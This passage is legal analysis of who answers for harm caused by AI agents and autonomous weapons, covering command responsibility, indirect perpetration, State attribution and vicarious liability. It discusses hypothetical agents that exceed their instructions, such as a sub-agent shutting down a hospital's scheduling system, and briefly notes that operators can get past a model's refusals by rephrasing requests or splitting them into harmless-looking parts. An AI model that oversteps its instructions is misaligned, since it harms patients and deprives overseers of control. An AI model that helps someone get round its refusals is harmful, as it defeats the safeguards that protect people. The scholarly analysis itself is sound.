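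She also argues that military command depends on responsible people at every level. A commander may delegate authority to use force only to someone who can bear responsibility for it, and he must then supervise that person. Military training assumes that soldiers have common sense and a basic morality, but a weapon has neither of these and has no legal obligations.

Buchan and Tsagourias could reply that an autonomous weapon, unlike a missile, makes decisions within limits that someone else sets, as a soldier does. Spadaro's second objection is to this comparison. A weapon is autonomous in the technical sense if it operates without intervention, but people can still control it by setting its goals, testing it and limiting its use. This is control over a tool, and effective control concerns people. A swarm of drones may be harder to control than a single missile, but that does not make it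 a group of soldiers.

Her argument is stronger under current law. The protocol's wording supports it, and the comparison with soldiers mostly shows that commanders have similar practical powers over soldiers and AI agents, but it does not show that the law attaches the same consequences to those powers.

A commander can still be responsible for what a weapon does if the weapon is a tool. In *The Soldier's Share*, Schieman argues that responsibility for sophisticated weapons belongs to the people who use them, and that shared responsibility and command responsibility are enough to assign it. He compares such weapons with Steven Green, a US soldier in Iraq who joined other soldiers in raping and murdering a fourteen-year-old girl and killing her family. Green had told a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill Iraqis, yet he remained on duty. Schieman thinks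 Green's leaders share the moral blame because they had overwhelming evidence that he could not be trusted to use force lawfully.

The comparison works well for moral blame, since a commander who keeps using a drone that cannot distinguish a market from a barracks makes a similar mistake. The comparison is less helpful for criminal liability because the drone, unlike Green, is not guilty of any crime.

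### A crime without a guilty mind

The most serious obstacle to extending command responsibility to machines is that it depends on someone else's crime. Spadaro argues that the subordinate must commit, or be about to commit, a complete crime, including its mental element. Under the Rome Statute, for instance, the war crime of attacking civilians requires the attacker to intentionally direct the attack at them.

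The first of Buchan and Tsagourias's two answers is that a machine might have the required state of mind. Under the Rome Statute, a person has knowledge if he is aware that a circumstance exists or that a consequence will normally follow from an act. A weapon can detect a target, and its code may predict the result of a strike. Spadaro replies that a guilty mind also implies that the wrongdoer is to blame, which no sensor reading can establish.

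Their second and preferred answer is that the outward act is enough. They point out that a commander has to intervene before a crime is complete. He can be liable even if nobody identifies the perpetrators, and they argue that in such cases nobody can have proved what the perpetrators were thinking. He can also be liable when a soldier who kills civilians has an excuse, such as mental impairment.

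None of these points is decisive. The duty to intervene early determines when a commander must act, but it does not follow that he is liable if no crime takes place. In Orić's case, the appeal judges accepted that subordinates could be unidentified but still required proof that a culpable subordinate existed. Spadaro says excuses apply in exceptional circumstances, whereas a machine can never form a guilty mind.

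This dispute stems from a disagreement about what a commander is convicted of. Buchan and Tsagourias think he is convicted of neglecting his own duty, and they cite a Yugoslavia tribunal judgment that took this view. If so, the subordinate's state of mind matters less. But they acknowledge that Article 28 makes a commander responsible "for" his subordinates' crimes, and Spadaro reports that most scholars and judges now read the doctrine that way.

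It is also hard to tell from the outward act alone whether a crime has happened. Civilians die in lawful attacks too, and whether a death is an accident or a war crime often depends on what the attacker knew or intended. If the attacker is a machine with no intentions, a court would have to look for the wrong in the commander's carelessness. States might have good reason to criminalise that carelessness, but they would be creating a new offence.

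### Retraining, suspending or deleting an agent

Spadaro also objects that a superior can neither punish a machine nor refer it for prosecution. She further argues that effective control means being able to carry out a superior's duties, so a person who cannot carry them out is not a superior.

That last step can be challenged. The tribunals' test is the ability to prevent *or* punish crimes, so being able to stop a weapon before it attacks might be enough. Buchan and Tsagourias also rely on the Rome Statute's word "repress", which the Bemba trial judges defined with verbs such as "restrain" and "subdue". A commander could repress a weapon's wrongdoing by fixing the defect or taking the weapon out of service. Scharf and Bazzy instead direct the discipline at the people responsible for the system.

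Whether correcting an AI agent could replace punishing it depends on the purpose of punishment. Spadaro lists retribution, incapacitation, deterrence and rehabilitation, and doubts that reprogramming or deactivating a weapon achieves any of them. She seems too strict about incapacitation, since a suspended agent can do no further harm. Retraining can also resemble rehabilitation, at least in its effect on behaviour. Retribution is harder to reproduce if Sparrow is right that only something that can suffer can be punished. Deterrence is also difficult, because deleting one agent doesn't give other agents a reason to behave better. It might deter the owner, who loses a useful tool, but that penalises a person rather than the agent.

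Many agents can run on the same model, so suspending one may leave the same fault in the others. The contractor in the hospital case can stop his agent, rewrite its instructions or remove its permissions, but usually only the company that developed the model can retrain it to correct the underlying fault.

Deleting the agent could also destroy evidence. A superior has a duty to establish the facts after a crime, and investigators may need the agent's instructions and records to find out which people were at fault. Suspending the agent and preserving its records come closest to what the doctrine requires of a superior. These steps protect potential victims and help prosecutors, though they do not punish anyone.

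### The people around the machine

In Spadaro's view, the doctrine still applies to the people who build and use autonomous weapons. If an operator deliberately sends a drone to attack civilians, his superior can be liable for failing to prevent or punish that crime, just as if the operator had used a rifle. A programmer's superior can also be liable, but only if the programmer committed a war crime. Prosecutors would have to prove the programmer's guilty mind, a connection with the armed conflict, and a causal link between his work and the attack.

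The doctrine also helps define how superiors should supervise their subordinates. Superiors should make sure that operators understand how the weapon works, how it may fail and how to deactivate it. They can decide how much autonomy it has on each mission, restrict where and when operators use it, and require reports on its attacks. Miller (2021), in *Command Responsibility*, turns similar duties into a standard for designing weapons. The design must allow commanders to understand the weapon's capabilities and limitations, limit at least the time and space in which it operates, and investigate effectively when it does something unexpected.

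Reports are especially important after a first failure. If a drone unexpectedly hits civilians, the operator may not have committed a crime, and then his superior is not liable either. But both now know of the danger, and Spadaro says the superior may have to suspend the system until it is fixed or be liable for crimes that operators later commit with it.

Even then, a conviction is far from guaranteed, because the ICC's general standard of intent requires virtual certainty about the consequences. An operator who merely suspects that the drone is still faulty may not meet it. Some war crimes have a lower threshold, but if the operator's state of mind doesn't meet the threshold that applies, the superior also escapes liability. This leaves a gap in liability for systems that are dangerously unreliable but not almost certain to cause harm.

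In two recent discussions, the commander's own fault is hard to separate from the machine's supposed crime. Zamani, in *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025), follows Spadaro in doubting that a machine can be a subordinate. He adds that commanders often lack the expertise to foresee how a weapon will behave, which weakens the "should have known" standard. Buchan and Tsagourias would answer that learning about the weapon is part of a commander's job. This seems right for known defects, but study cannot make every action of a highly adaptive system foreseeable.

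In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Gerald Mako writes that command responsibility fails for autonomous weapons because it was designed for human hierarchies. He later calls it a key accountability mechanism that could make commanders liable for deploying systems with foreseeable, serious defects. These claims are consistent only if the second concerns the commander's own decision to deploy the weapon. But prosecutors would then need to show that this decision was a crime, or that a human subordinate committed one.

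### Agents that take orders in words

Scharf and Bazzy, Zamani and Mako all write about weapons or targeting software. An agent built on a language model looks more like a subordinate than these systems. Its user can tell it in ordinary language to copy a company's files but leave hospital systems alone, ask it to explain its plan, and correct it before it acts. It can also apply a general instruction to a situation nobody described in advance. This weakens the part of Spadaro's argument that relies on machines lacking the flexibility that training assumes.

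It does not affect her main point. Following verbal instructions well does not give software legal obligations or make it liable to punishment. An agent also does not acquire a guilty mind by writing that it intends to shut down a server. But that text could be important evidence against a person. If the agent announced the shutdown in advance and the contractor read the message, he would find it hard to deny that he knew. The message would prove much less if it was buried in thousands of lines of output. Buchan and Tsagourias say the same of weapons whose reports are unmanageable.

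Written instructions may also help show what a superior wanted. Zamani discusses "Advance Control Directives", in which commanders would record their legal and operational intentions before deploying a weapon. The text given to a language-model agent can serve a similar purpose without a separate procedure, if somebody keeps it. Zamani warns that a machine may misinterpret a directive, so the record may show what the commander wanted but not explain what the weapon did.

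Current language-model agents refuse requests that trigger their safety rules. They therefore fit less well with Buchan and Tsagourias's account of disobedience, in which a weapon that departs from its instructions is processing them differently, not refusing them. Someone other than the user usually sets the safety rules, so the user's authority over the agent is incomplete. Effective control is still possible, because it can be shared, but the agent is less like a soldier with a single chain of command.

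Delegation makes an arrangement of AI agents look more like a military hierarchy, but it also weakens the control that would justify treating it as one. A coordinating agent that gives tasks to sub-agents resembles an officer passing on orders, and the tribunals allow a superior to exercise control through any number of intermediaries. But Buchan and Tsagourias require a functioning system of command and say that control over a single episode is not enough. A sub-agent that another company runs, and that joins the task for only a few minutes, may never become part of such a system. The user may not know the sub-agent exists and may be unable to stop it.

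### Two readings of the hospital and the market

The doctrine covers only international crimes, so it would apply to the hospital case only if the shutdown was part of a war crime. Buchan and Tsagourias discuss only military commanders, and extending their theory to the contractor would bring in the stricter test for civilian superiors. He would have to have known that the shutdown was coming or deliberately ignored clear signs of it. If he read the agent's warning and let the agent continue, he might be liable as its superior, provided that he had effective control over the sub-agent responsible. The case against the hidden client is weaker, because paying for the records does not show that he could stop the agent or discipline the contractor.

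On Spadaro's reading, the sub-agent has committed no crime, so the contractor cannot be liable as its superior under command responsibility. The client could be liable as the contractor's superior only if the client had effective control over the contractor and the contractor had committed an international crime, but nothing suggests that the contractor wanted or expected the shutdown. Ordinary criminal law might still punish the contractor for breaking into the company's systems.

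The difference is clearer in the market case. On Buchan and Tsagourias's reading, the officer is the drones' superior. If the drones had confused markets with military targets before and he launched them anyway, he might be liable for failing to prevent the attack, even though he honestly believed they would hit a military target. On Spadaro's reading, he is simply the person who used the weapon. A court would have to ask whether he had the state of mind the war crime requires. If he did not, neither he nor his superiors would be liable for his act.

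The foreign liaison could also come within the first reading if he did more than send coordinates, for example if his government supplied the drones and enabled him to monitor them and call off their attacks from abroad. He might then have effective control over the drones but none over the militia. Spadaro would treat this as control over a weapon, which could be evidence of the liaison's own part in the attack but would not make him a superior.

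## Treating the person or State behind the agent as the author of the act

If an AI agent is only a tool, prosecutors can charge the person who used it with committing the crime himself, without needing a guilty subordinate. A sniper commits murder even though the bullet kills the victim. On this view, the contractor who runs an agent and the officer who launches drones are in the same position as the sniper, although their weapons are more complicated.

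Being the author of a crime is a more serious charge than failing to supervise, and harder to prove. A court can convict a military commander who merely should have known of his troops' crimes, but it can treat someone as the author of a crime only if he controlled it and, in most cases, meant it to happen.

### Committing a crime through someone else

Article 25(3)(a) of the Rome Statute covers anyone who commits a crime "as an individual, jointly with another or through another person", whether or not that other person is criminally responsible. The ICC's *Decision on the confirmation of charges* (2008) gave an influential interpretation of this provision in the case against Germain Katanga and Mathieu Ngudjolo Chui, two Congolese militia leaders. Prosecutors accused them of directing a 2003 attack on the village of Bogoro that killed about 200 civilians.

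The ICC (2008) had to separate perpetrators, who commit a crime, from accessories, who only contribute to it. The judges asked who controlled the crime. A person can control a crime by carrying it out himself, by performing a task without which a joint plan would fail, or by controlling the will of those who carry it out. The judges rejected two simple tests. One counted only people who physically carried out part of the crime, which would have left out anyone who acted through others. The other depended on a person's intentions, and would have turned people whom the Statute treats as accessories into perpetrators.

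The simplest way to commit a crime through another person is to use someone innocent. That person may be acting under a mistaken belief or duress, or may lack the capacity to be blamed. If the client in the hospital case told the contractor that the supplier had hired them to test its security, and the contractor reasonably believed it, the contractor would be an innocent instrument and the client would be the author of the break-in.

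Leaders of death squads and armies usually work through people who know exactly what they are doing. In 1963 the German criminal lawyer Claus Roxin argued that such a leader can still be a perpetrator, alongside the person who pulls the trigger, if he controls a hierarchical organisation whose members are replaceable and which carries out his orders almost automatically. According to a passage that the Case Matrix Network quotes, the organisation must also be large enough to supply substitutes for those who refuse. The leader doesn't need to know who will carry out the order, because anyone who refuses can be replaced. The Katanga judges adopted this theory and added that a leader can secure obedience through violent training, for example of abducted children.

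Critics find it contradictory to call someone both a responsible adult and another person's tool. A lower court in Argentina used the theory against the leaders of the military junta, but the Supreme Court rejected it, partly for this reason. German courts, however, applied it to killings at the East German border. The ICC judges answered the critics that the Statute expressly recognises that a person can commit a crime through someone who is also responsible for it. Judge Christine Van den Wyngaert later objected, in a separate opinion in Ngudjolo's case, that placing an anonymous organisation between the leader and the killer dilutes the personal influence that should justify the leader's guilt.

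The ICC convicted neither man under Roxin's theory. It acquitted Ngudjolo in 2012. It convicted Katanga in 2014, but only as an accessory, because the evidence did not show that his militia obeyed him in the way the theory requires.

### Replaceable and compliant

AI agents seem to fit Roxin's description better than soldiers do. He wrote that the organisation functions "as if it were automatic", a metaphor for an army that is almost literally true of software. An operator can replace a failed agent with a copy in seconds, without having to train, pay or frighten it. Tomašev and colleagues observed that an agent will also carry out a wide range of orders without questioning them.

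However, an AI agent that refuses an order can be harder to replace than a soldier who does. If a soldier refuses to shoot, his commander can look for someone with fewer scruples, but a second copy of the same model has had the same safety training and may well refuse too. The operator would have to rephrase the request, divide it into harmless-looking parts or switch to another model. The vendor can also close his account, whereas the leader of a death squad does not usually depend on an outside company for his men. An operator who runs a model on his own computers faces fewer of these obstacles.

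A bigger difference is in what compliance means. According to the Katanga judges, the leader is a perpetrator because he essentially decides "whether and how" the crime happens. Someone who tells an agent to shut down a hospital's scheduling system decides both, but someone who tells it to get a company's records decides whether it starts work and leaves much of the "how" to the agent. The agent may comply perfectly and still do something the director never had in mind. The comparison with Roxin's organisation therefore works best when the director asked for the harm itself, but it is least needed then, because he could simply be treated as someone using a weapon.

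### Whether the "other person" can be a machine

Article 25(3)(a) creates a further problem because an AI agent is not "another person". An article on the law blog Rethinking SLIC argues that both indirect perpetration and control over an organisation require a human being who ultimately carries out the crime. It also argues that the simpler charge of direct perpetration fails if an autonomous weapon itself decides to attack, and that the nearest human has too little control when the weapon is fast, distant and able to learn.

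The first point is right on the wording. Article 22 of the Statute also forbids judges from extending the definition of a crime by analogy, so a court should hesitate before reading "person" to include software. The second point goes too far. Someone who buries a landmine in a school playground is the author of the explosion, even though he does not choose which child will step on it or when, and may be in another country when it explodes. An autonomous weapon makes a more complicated selection than a mine, but if its user launches it to kill civilians, that selection is part of his plan. The blog itself accepts that people who deliberately design or activate a machine to break the laws of war may be liable.

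The gap in the wording is also narrower than it appears, because it matters mainly when prosecutors try to treat the machine itself as the perpetrator. A director who operates the agent directly is using a weapon. If the director works through a human operator, that operator is "another person", and the question is whether the director controlled him.

An agent might also recruit a human, for instance by hiring a courier online to deliver a bomb he believes is an ordinary parcel. The courier is then the innocent person, and the agent is only the means the director used to deceive him.

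### Coded orders and handlers

Prosecutors still have to prove the director's control, often without a written order. For example, they allege that Rodrigo Duterte, the former president of the Philippines, headed the Davao Death Squad, a group of police and hitmen, while he was mayor and vice mayor of Davao City. As president, he allegedly extended its methods to the whole country. The charges cover 76 murders and two attempted murders, which prosecutors present as a sample.

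ICC judges unanimously confirmed the charges against Rodrigo Duterte in April 2026, according to the court's *Situation in the Philippines* (2026). They found "substantial grounds to believe" that he committed the crimes, which is enough to send a case to trial but is not a conviction. He pleaded not guilty on 30 November (ABC News, *Ex-Philippines strongman Rodrigo Duterte pleads not guilty to crimes against humanity*, 2026) and denies authorising extrajudicial killings (ABC News, *Ex-Philippine President Duterte's trial opens at International Criminal Court*, 2026).

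The main theory is indirect co-perpetration, in which several leaders share a plan and carry it out through people they control. The ICC's *Decision on the confirmation of charges against Mr Rodrigo Roa Duterte* (2026) sets out evidence from witnesses inside the network, who described orders passing from Duterte through close associates to police "handlers", who gave them to the killers. They said the squad needed his clearance to kill. One witness said that when Duterte was vice mayor, a target counted as approved if he raised no objection.

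The defence argued that "neutralise", the word in the official plans, meant lawful arrest. The judges relied on insiders who said it meant killing, and on a list of targets that recorded people as neutralised on the day they died. Some of Duterte's speeches and official documents told police to use lethal force only in self-defence. The judges gave those passages little weight because the same speeches and documents contained instructions to kill unlawfully.

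One witness also said squad members were "ghost employees" of city hall, and a 2013 city document listed a member as an auxiliary worker. Other witnesses described guns, vehicles, safe houses and cash rewards. Several said that members who disobeyed or tried to leave were tortured or killed. The charges that the judges confirmed described the killers as "fungible within the apparatus".

Perhaps the most telling evidence is from January 2017, when Duterte temporarily took the national police out of the anti-drug campaign. The data then showed the first sustained drop in killings since he had become president. This suggests that he could reduce at least some of the violence, though a drop after a public order is weaker evidence that he had ordered each killing.

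Investigators could look for similar evidence about an AI agent even without a recorded order. They could ask who paid for its computing, who approved its targets, what its code words meant, and whether the attacks stopped when a suspect withdrew the agent's access. But Duterte was a public figure whose associates could testify about him, while an agent's sub-agents hold no comparable information about an anonymous client.

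### Leaders who help but do not control

When a leader did not control the forces that committed a crime, prosecutors can still charge the leader with aiding and abetting, as an accessory. Momčilo Perišić was chief of the general staff of the Yugoslav Army during the Bosnian war. He did not command the Bosnian Serb army, which besieged Sarajevo and carried out the Srebrenica massacre, but his army supplied it with ammunition, fuel and officers. Many of those officers, including the Bosnian Serb commander Ratko Mladić, stayed on the Yugoslav payroll through a special personnel centre. Records of Belgrade's Supreme Defence Council showed that Perišić had taken part in decisions about this support. In 2011 the Yugoslavia tribunal sentenced him to 27 years.

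The appeal judges acquitted Perišić in 2013. They held that prosecutors had to prove "specific direction", meaning that his help was aimed at the crimes and not just at the general Bosnian Serb war effort. That aim might be obvious when a helper is at the scene, but the judges required explicit proof when he was far away. The Bosnian Serb army also fought lawful battles, and the evidence did not show that Perišić had directed supplies towards its crimes.

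This rule favours remote supporters, who can nearly always point to some lawful use for what they send. The appeal judges of the Special Court for Sierra Leone rejected it in September 2013, in the case of the former Liberian president Charles Taylor. A different panel of the Yugoslavia tribunal's own appeal judges also rejected it in January 2014, in the case of Nikola Šainović and other Serbian officials. Both panels held that the help must have a substantial effect on the crime and that the helper must know he is assisting it. Perišić's acquittal nevertheless stood, because the Yugoslavia tribunal refused to reopen it.

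Taylor's case shows that a court can establish a leader's role in crimes committed across a border. Rebels in Sierra Leone murdered, raped and mutilated civilians while he was in Liberia. Former insiders and radio operators described arms shipments, couriers carrying diamonds, a rebel guesthouse in Monrovia and radio messages warning of air raids. The trial judges found that Taylor had helped the rebel commander Sam Bockarie plan an offensive in late 1998 and told him to make it "fearful". They also linked ammunition Taylor had supplied to particular attacks. In 2012 the court sentenced him to 50 years for planning and for aiding and abetting the crimes.

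But the judges found that his influence over the rebels' leaders, though substantial, fell short of effective control, and they did not accept that he had ordered the crimes. His conviction for planning came closest to treating him as an author, since it depended on his part in designing the offensive.

The ICC made a similar distinction in its 2025 judgment on two leaders of the Anti-Balaka militia in the Central African Republic. As Heinze explains in *The Trial Judgment in Yekatom and Ngaïssona*, the court convicted Alfred Yekatom, who had founded and led his own armed group, partly for committing crimes through others. Patrice-Edouard Ngaïssona had provided money, logistics and political leadership. The judges convicted him only as an accessory, rejecting the theory that he had committed the crimes through others.

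Under the Rome Statute, an accessory must act "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime, a stricter test than knowledge. But the accessory need not want every crime that follows, and the judges in the Ngaïssona and Duterte cases held that the help need not reach any minimum level. Heinze worries that without some threshold, such as an increase in the risk of the crime, the rule may criminalize neutral acts like humanitarian aid. Paying for an AI agent's computing account is also an ordinary act, and only the payer's purpose would make it criminal.

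### When the act counts as a State's

A State can answer for an attack even if no court convicts an individual. If its officials run an AI agent in their official capacity, their conduct is the State's conduct, even if they exceed their authority, and nobody has to prove that the State controlled an outside group. Attribution is harder when a State works through a militia or a hired hacker, because Article 8 of the International Law Commission's articles then requires proof of the State's instructions, direction or control.

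The International Court of Justice set a demanding test for such control in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986). The United States had financed, trained, armed and helped to organise the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. The court held that this support did not make the contras' abuses acts of the United States. Nicaragua had to show that the United States had effective control of the particular operations in which the abuses took place. This test is separate from the "effective control" test in command responsibility.

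The court did, however, attribute several attacks on Nicaraguan ports and oil installations to the United States. Latin American operatives, whom the court never identified, had carried them out on the direct instructions of US personnel, who also planned and supported the operations. A court can therefore attribute an act to a State without identifying the people who carried it out, as long as the evidence connects their operation to the State.

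The Yugoslavia tribunal proposed a looser test in 1999, in the appeal of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb convicted of crimes against Muslims and Croats. The judges had to decide whether Belgrade's role made the Bosnian war an international conflict. They held that a State is responsible for the acts of an organised military group if it has overall control of the group. The State must finance, train, equip or support the group and help to organise, coordinate or plan its military activity, but it need not direct each operation. For individuals and unorganised groups, the judges still required specific instructions or the State's public approval afterwards.

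| | Nicaragua test | Tadić test |
|---|---|---|
| What the State must control | The operation in which the violation occurred | The organised group as a whole |
| Is money, training and equipment enough? | No | No, the State must also help organise, coordinate or plan |
| Proof about the particular attack | Needed | Not needed |

The Tadić test of overall control suits hidden chains of command better, because the order for a particular attack is the easiest thing for a State to conceal. But in 2007, in Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia, the International Court of Justice rejected it as a test of State responsibility. The Court thought the test might be suitable for classifying a conflict, but found that it stretched the connection between a State's conduct and its responsibility too far. It did not attribute the Srebrenica massacre to Serbia, although it held that Serbia had breached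 its own duty to prevent the genocide. The Nicaragua test therefore prevails in claims between States.

Neither test was designed for a collection of AI agents. If a private contractor runs them for a State, the court should ask whether the State instructed or controlled the contractor, because the contractor's control over the agents does not show that it did.

### Harm the director never meant

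Even complete control over an agent does not prove that its director intended the harm. An agent may exceed its instructions, or follow them by means the director did not expect. Under Article 30 of the Rome Statute, a perpetrator must have both intent and knowledge unless another rule provides otherwise. The ICC explained in Katanga's case that this covers both someone who wants a result and someone who does not want it but knows it will follow in the ordinary course of events. Later judges have taken such knowledge to mean virtual certainty.

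Recklessness requires less than virtual certainty. A reckless person knows there is a serious and unjustified risk of harm and takes it anyway. If the contractor thought there was a one-in-five chance that his agent would disable a hospital system and still let it run, he was reckless but not virtually certain of the result. The Katanga judges left open whether Article 30 covers a person who foresees a possible crime and accepts it, but later ICC decisions have held that it does not.

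Other courts have been less strict. In the case of Stanislav Galić, who commanded Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo, the Yugoslavia tribunal held that "wilfully" attacking civilians includes doing so recklessly. The same drone strike might therefore be a war crime under that tribunal's case law but not under the ICC's.

Using a weapon many times makes the question harder. Suppose a drone has a 1 percent chance of mistaking civilians for fighters on each launch, independent of the other launches. Over 1,000 launches, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.99^1000, or more than 99.99 percent. Prosecutors might therefore argue that a commander who plans the whole campaign is virtually certain that it will kill civilians. The judges in Duterte's case applied virtual certainty to the plan as a whole, without requiring that every person targeted would be killed, but the alleged plan there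 was to kill the people on the lists. A commander who expects occasional errors still does not intend to direct an attack at civilians, and commanders using ordinary artillery also know that some shells will go astray.

Rethinking SLIC suggests changing the law to cover programmers and commanders who recklessly design or deploy weapons capable of atrocities. The change would cover an officer who launches drones he knows confuse markets with barracks, but not one who never thought about the danger. It would also require courts to decide how much risk is acceptable in war. This reform seems more honest than pretending that the reckless officer intended the attack, because it would hold him responsible for his recklessness.

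### The contractor, the client and the liaison

In the hospital case, the contractor is the author of the break-in if he knew he had no permission to take the records. Whether he is also the author of the shutdown is less certain, but national law can be broader than the Rome Statute. The United Kingdom's Computer Misuse Act punishes unauthorised acts that cause serious harm to human welfare, and recklessness about that harm is enough. The Act counts causing an act to be done as doing it, so prosecutors would not have to present the agent as a person, but they would still have to prove that the contractor recognised the risk.

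The client is harder to treat as an author. The contractor made his own decision to break in, unless the client deceived or coerced him, or controlled an organisation in which he was replaceable. The client may have encouraged or assisted that crime, but paying for records does not show an intention to shut down a hospital system.

In the market case, the officer is a direct perpetrator if he knew the coordinates were for a market and launched the drones to kill the people there. If the liaison knowingly sent the market's coordinates and told the officer they belonged to an army base, he used the officer as an innocent instrument. The charge would be committing a crime through another person, which the Statute already provides for. If both men knew the truth, the liaison could be a joint perpetrator or an accessory, depending on how essential his part was. If he sent the location of a real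 military target nearby and the software chose the market instead, probably neither man had the required intent.

If the liaison sent the coordinates as an official of the foreign State, that act is the State's own conduct, even if his name never emerges. The militia's attack is a separate act. If the State instructed the militia to strike the market, the attack is also the State's conduct. If it instructed a strike on a nearby base, the Commission's commentary suggests that a State does not generally assume the risk that private actors will carry out lawful instructions unlawfully. The families' government would then have to show that the State controlled the operation, for example by monitoring the drones and deciding when to call them off.

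## Making the principal pay without proof of fault

Criminal convictions and claims between States bring most victims little money. A patient harmed when a hospital's scheduling system goes down needs someone to pay for treatment. The doctrine of respondeat superior, Latin for "let the master answer", can make an employer pay without proof that the employer intended the harm, foresaw it or was careless.

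The rule has four requirements, however, and each assumes that the worker is a person.

### The four requirements

The worker and the employer must have an agency relationship, but it does not have to involve pay. Under the American Law Institute's rules, an employer can be liable for a volunteer.

The worker must also be an employee, whose methods the principal has the right to control, and not an independent contractor. *A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm* (Huberman, 2021) lists other signs that courts look for, such as whether workers bring their own equipment, hire their own helpers, risk their own money and stand to make a profit. A company is usually liable if its van driver runs someone over, but not if the driver of a taxi it has booked does. Courts make exceptions for especially dangerous work and for some duties that a person cannot delegate.

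The employee must commit a tort. The employer's liability derives from the employee's, so if the van driver was careful and the accident was nobody's fault, the employer owes nothing.

Finally, the employee must have been acting within the scope of employment. This covers assigned work and other conduct under the employer's control, including some conduct the employer has forbidden. It does not cover what English judges have called "a frolic of his own", a phrase from the 1834 case of Joel v. Morison. A driver who takes a detour on the way to a delivery is still at work, but one who borrows the van to visit friends may not be.

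Courts draw this line in different places. Under the American Law Institute's rules, an act is outside the scope of employment if it is part of an independent course of conduct that the employee does not intend to serve any purpose of the employer. Other courts look at the risks that come with the job. Huberman describes a 1968 US case, Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States, in which a drunken Coast Guard sailor turned wheels on a drydock wall for no apparent reason, causing his ship to fall against the dock and damage it. The government had to pay because drunken sailors crossing the dock were a characteristic risk of running the ship. California also considers risk. According to the case notes on Justia's page about the state's standard jury instructions, *CACI No. 3720. Scope of Employment*, an employee's act can be within the scope even if his main motive was to benefit himself.

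The two approaches often lead to the same result for human employees. They lead to different results for software, which has no purposes of its own to compare with its employer's but can create characteristic risks.

### A hidden employer and a visible worker

Respondeat superior applies even if the victim did not know the employer existed. A pedestrian hit by an unmarked van can sue the driver immediately, and the driver's employer once she finds out who that is.

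Contract law offers similar protection. According to Open Casebook, a human agent is usually bound by a contract made for an unidentified or undisclosed principal. Under the American Law Institute's rules, an undisclosed principal who later comes to light cannot rely on private instructions that gave the agent less authority than an outsider would reasonably have assumed. If the principal knew that the agent was exceeding its authority in a way that might mislead people, and took no reasonable steps to warn them, the principal is liable to those who relied on the agent and suffered a loss.

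These rules do little for hospital patients, who made no contract with anyone in the chain. The rule that matters to them is that human agents remain personally liable for their own torts, even when working for someone else. Cheong, Hua and colleagues, in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, describe this rule as a way to ensure that injured third parties still have a remedy. If a human intruder had shut down the scheduling system, the patients could have sued him while investigators looked for his employer.

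If the intruder is software instead of a person, the patients can't sue it or question it under oath. A human intruder might name his employer to avoid paying all the damages himself. The software's records may show what the contractor typed, but not who hired the contractor. An employer who pays for an employee's tort can normally seek repayment from the employee, but can't recover anything from software.

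The most serious problem is that software may be unable to commit a tort. In that case, there is no tort for which the employer can be held liable. Huberman points out the odd result that someone who would be liable for doing a task badly might escape liability by giving it to a machine.

### Software as a penniless employee

Respondeat superior lets victims sue an employer for harm an employee causes at work, partly because many employees are close to "judgment-proof", or too poor to be worth suing. AI is an extreme case of this problem because software has no assets, and *AI Entities as AI Agents* (Lior, 2020) treats that as a reason to apply the doctrine to AI.

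Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI systems exist to carry out tasks for people, who get the benefit of their work.
2. The systems cannot pay for the harm they cause, and their victims can rarely do anything to protect themselves.
3. The people in control can train and supervise the systems, buy insurance, and decide how much to use them.
4. Those people should therefore pay for the harm, whether or not they were at fault.

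A negligence rule encourages an operator to run each agent carefully, but it gives a careful operator no reason to run ten agents instead of ten thousand. Requiring him to pay for every accident, including those that care would not have prevented, makes him consider whether the extra agents are worth the risk, but only if he expects to be found.

Lior offers two tests for identifying the principal, which are who sent the AI on the task and who was best able to monitor and guide it. She prefers the second, the control test, because an AI system often serves its user continuously instead of carrying out a single mission. In her example, a security robot runs over a small child in a shopping mall's car park. The mall is the principal if it chose the robot's route and could monitor it, but the designer may also be liable if it knew of the fault and did not update the software. She expects designers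 to be the principals more often while a technology is new, and operators more often once it is in common use.

Lior also considers an AI system that a hacker takes over remotely, which is close to the problem of the hidden director. The hacker is then the "ad-hoc principal", but is usually hard to find. The owner could have done little to prevent the attack, so Lior would make the designer, programmer or manufacturer pay. This gives the victim a known and probably solvent defendant, but it departs from her own test, since the manufacturer was not guiding the system when it did the harm. The better justification is that manufacturers can make their products harder to hijack, which is an argument more about product safety than employment. Lior offers the example only to illustrate how complicated such cases can be.

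### Legal agents that are not persons

Lior thinks everything an AI system does falls within the scope of its work. Unlike an employee, it has no private life and only serves its principal, so it can never go on a frolic of its own. Its typical failing, on Lior's account, is "excessive loyalty", where it pursues a task by bizarre or extreme means.

Huberman also favours vicarious liability, but he would not make someone pay for every accident a machine causes. That would be a form of absolute liability, which he considers foreign to tort law. He wants to keep the requirements of a tort and a limited scope, and adapt them to machines.

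Huberman proposes treating machines as "pure legal agents", an idea he takes from Samir Chopra and Laurence White. Such an agent can make the person who deploys it liable, but it is not a legal person, because it has no rights or duties of its own and nobody can sue it. Agency law normally requires the agent's consent and imposes a duty of loyalty, but he thinks these requirements exist because human agents have interests of their own that may conflict with the principal's. A machine has no such interests, so the law can drop both requirements for machines.

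Huberman uses the risk-based approach from the drydock case to decide what falls within the scope of a machine's work. The person who deploys a self-driving car would be liable for its driving errors. That person might not be liable if the car, while experimenting with saving energy, started its engine in a closed garage to recharge its battery and killed someone with carbon monoxide.

He developed the theory for machines with bodies, such as cars and surgical robots, but its reasoning seems to apply equally well to software that can shut down a hospital's systems. A bigger difficulty is that he does not decide whether the user, whose goals the machine pursues, or the manufacturer, who designed its behavior, counts as deploying it. He leaves that choice to policymakers. It would determine whether a victim who knows the manufacturer but not the user can hold a known party liable.

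### Objections to the comparison

Under US agency law, computer programs are merely instruments of the people who use them, as Powell explains in an article on legal personhood for AI. Lior and Huberman therefore propose changing the law.

*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) argues that the change would be a mistake. Desai and Riedl would instead use agency law to identify problems for engineers to solve, such as agents that exceed their authority. Much of their solution relies on APIs, the interfaces through which programs send each other requests. If the hospital supplier's scheduling system had accepted shutdown requests only from a few authorised accounts, the agent's request might have failed. They would also train agents to be loyal to their users and avoid conflicts of interest. These measures could prevent much harm, but they do not compensate anyone when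 prevention fails, and a more loyal agent would also serve a dishonest client more faithfully.

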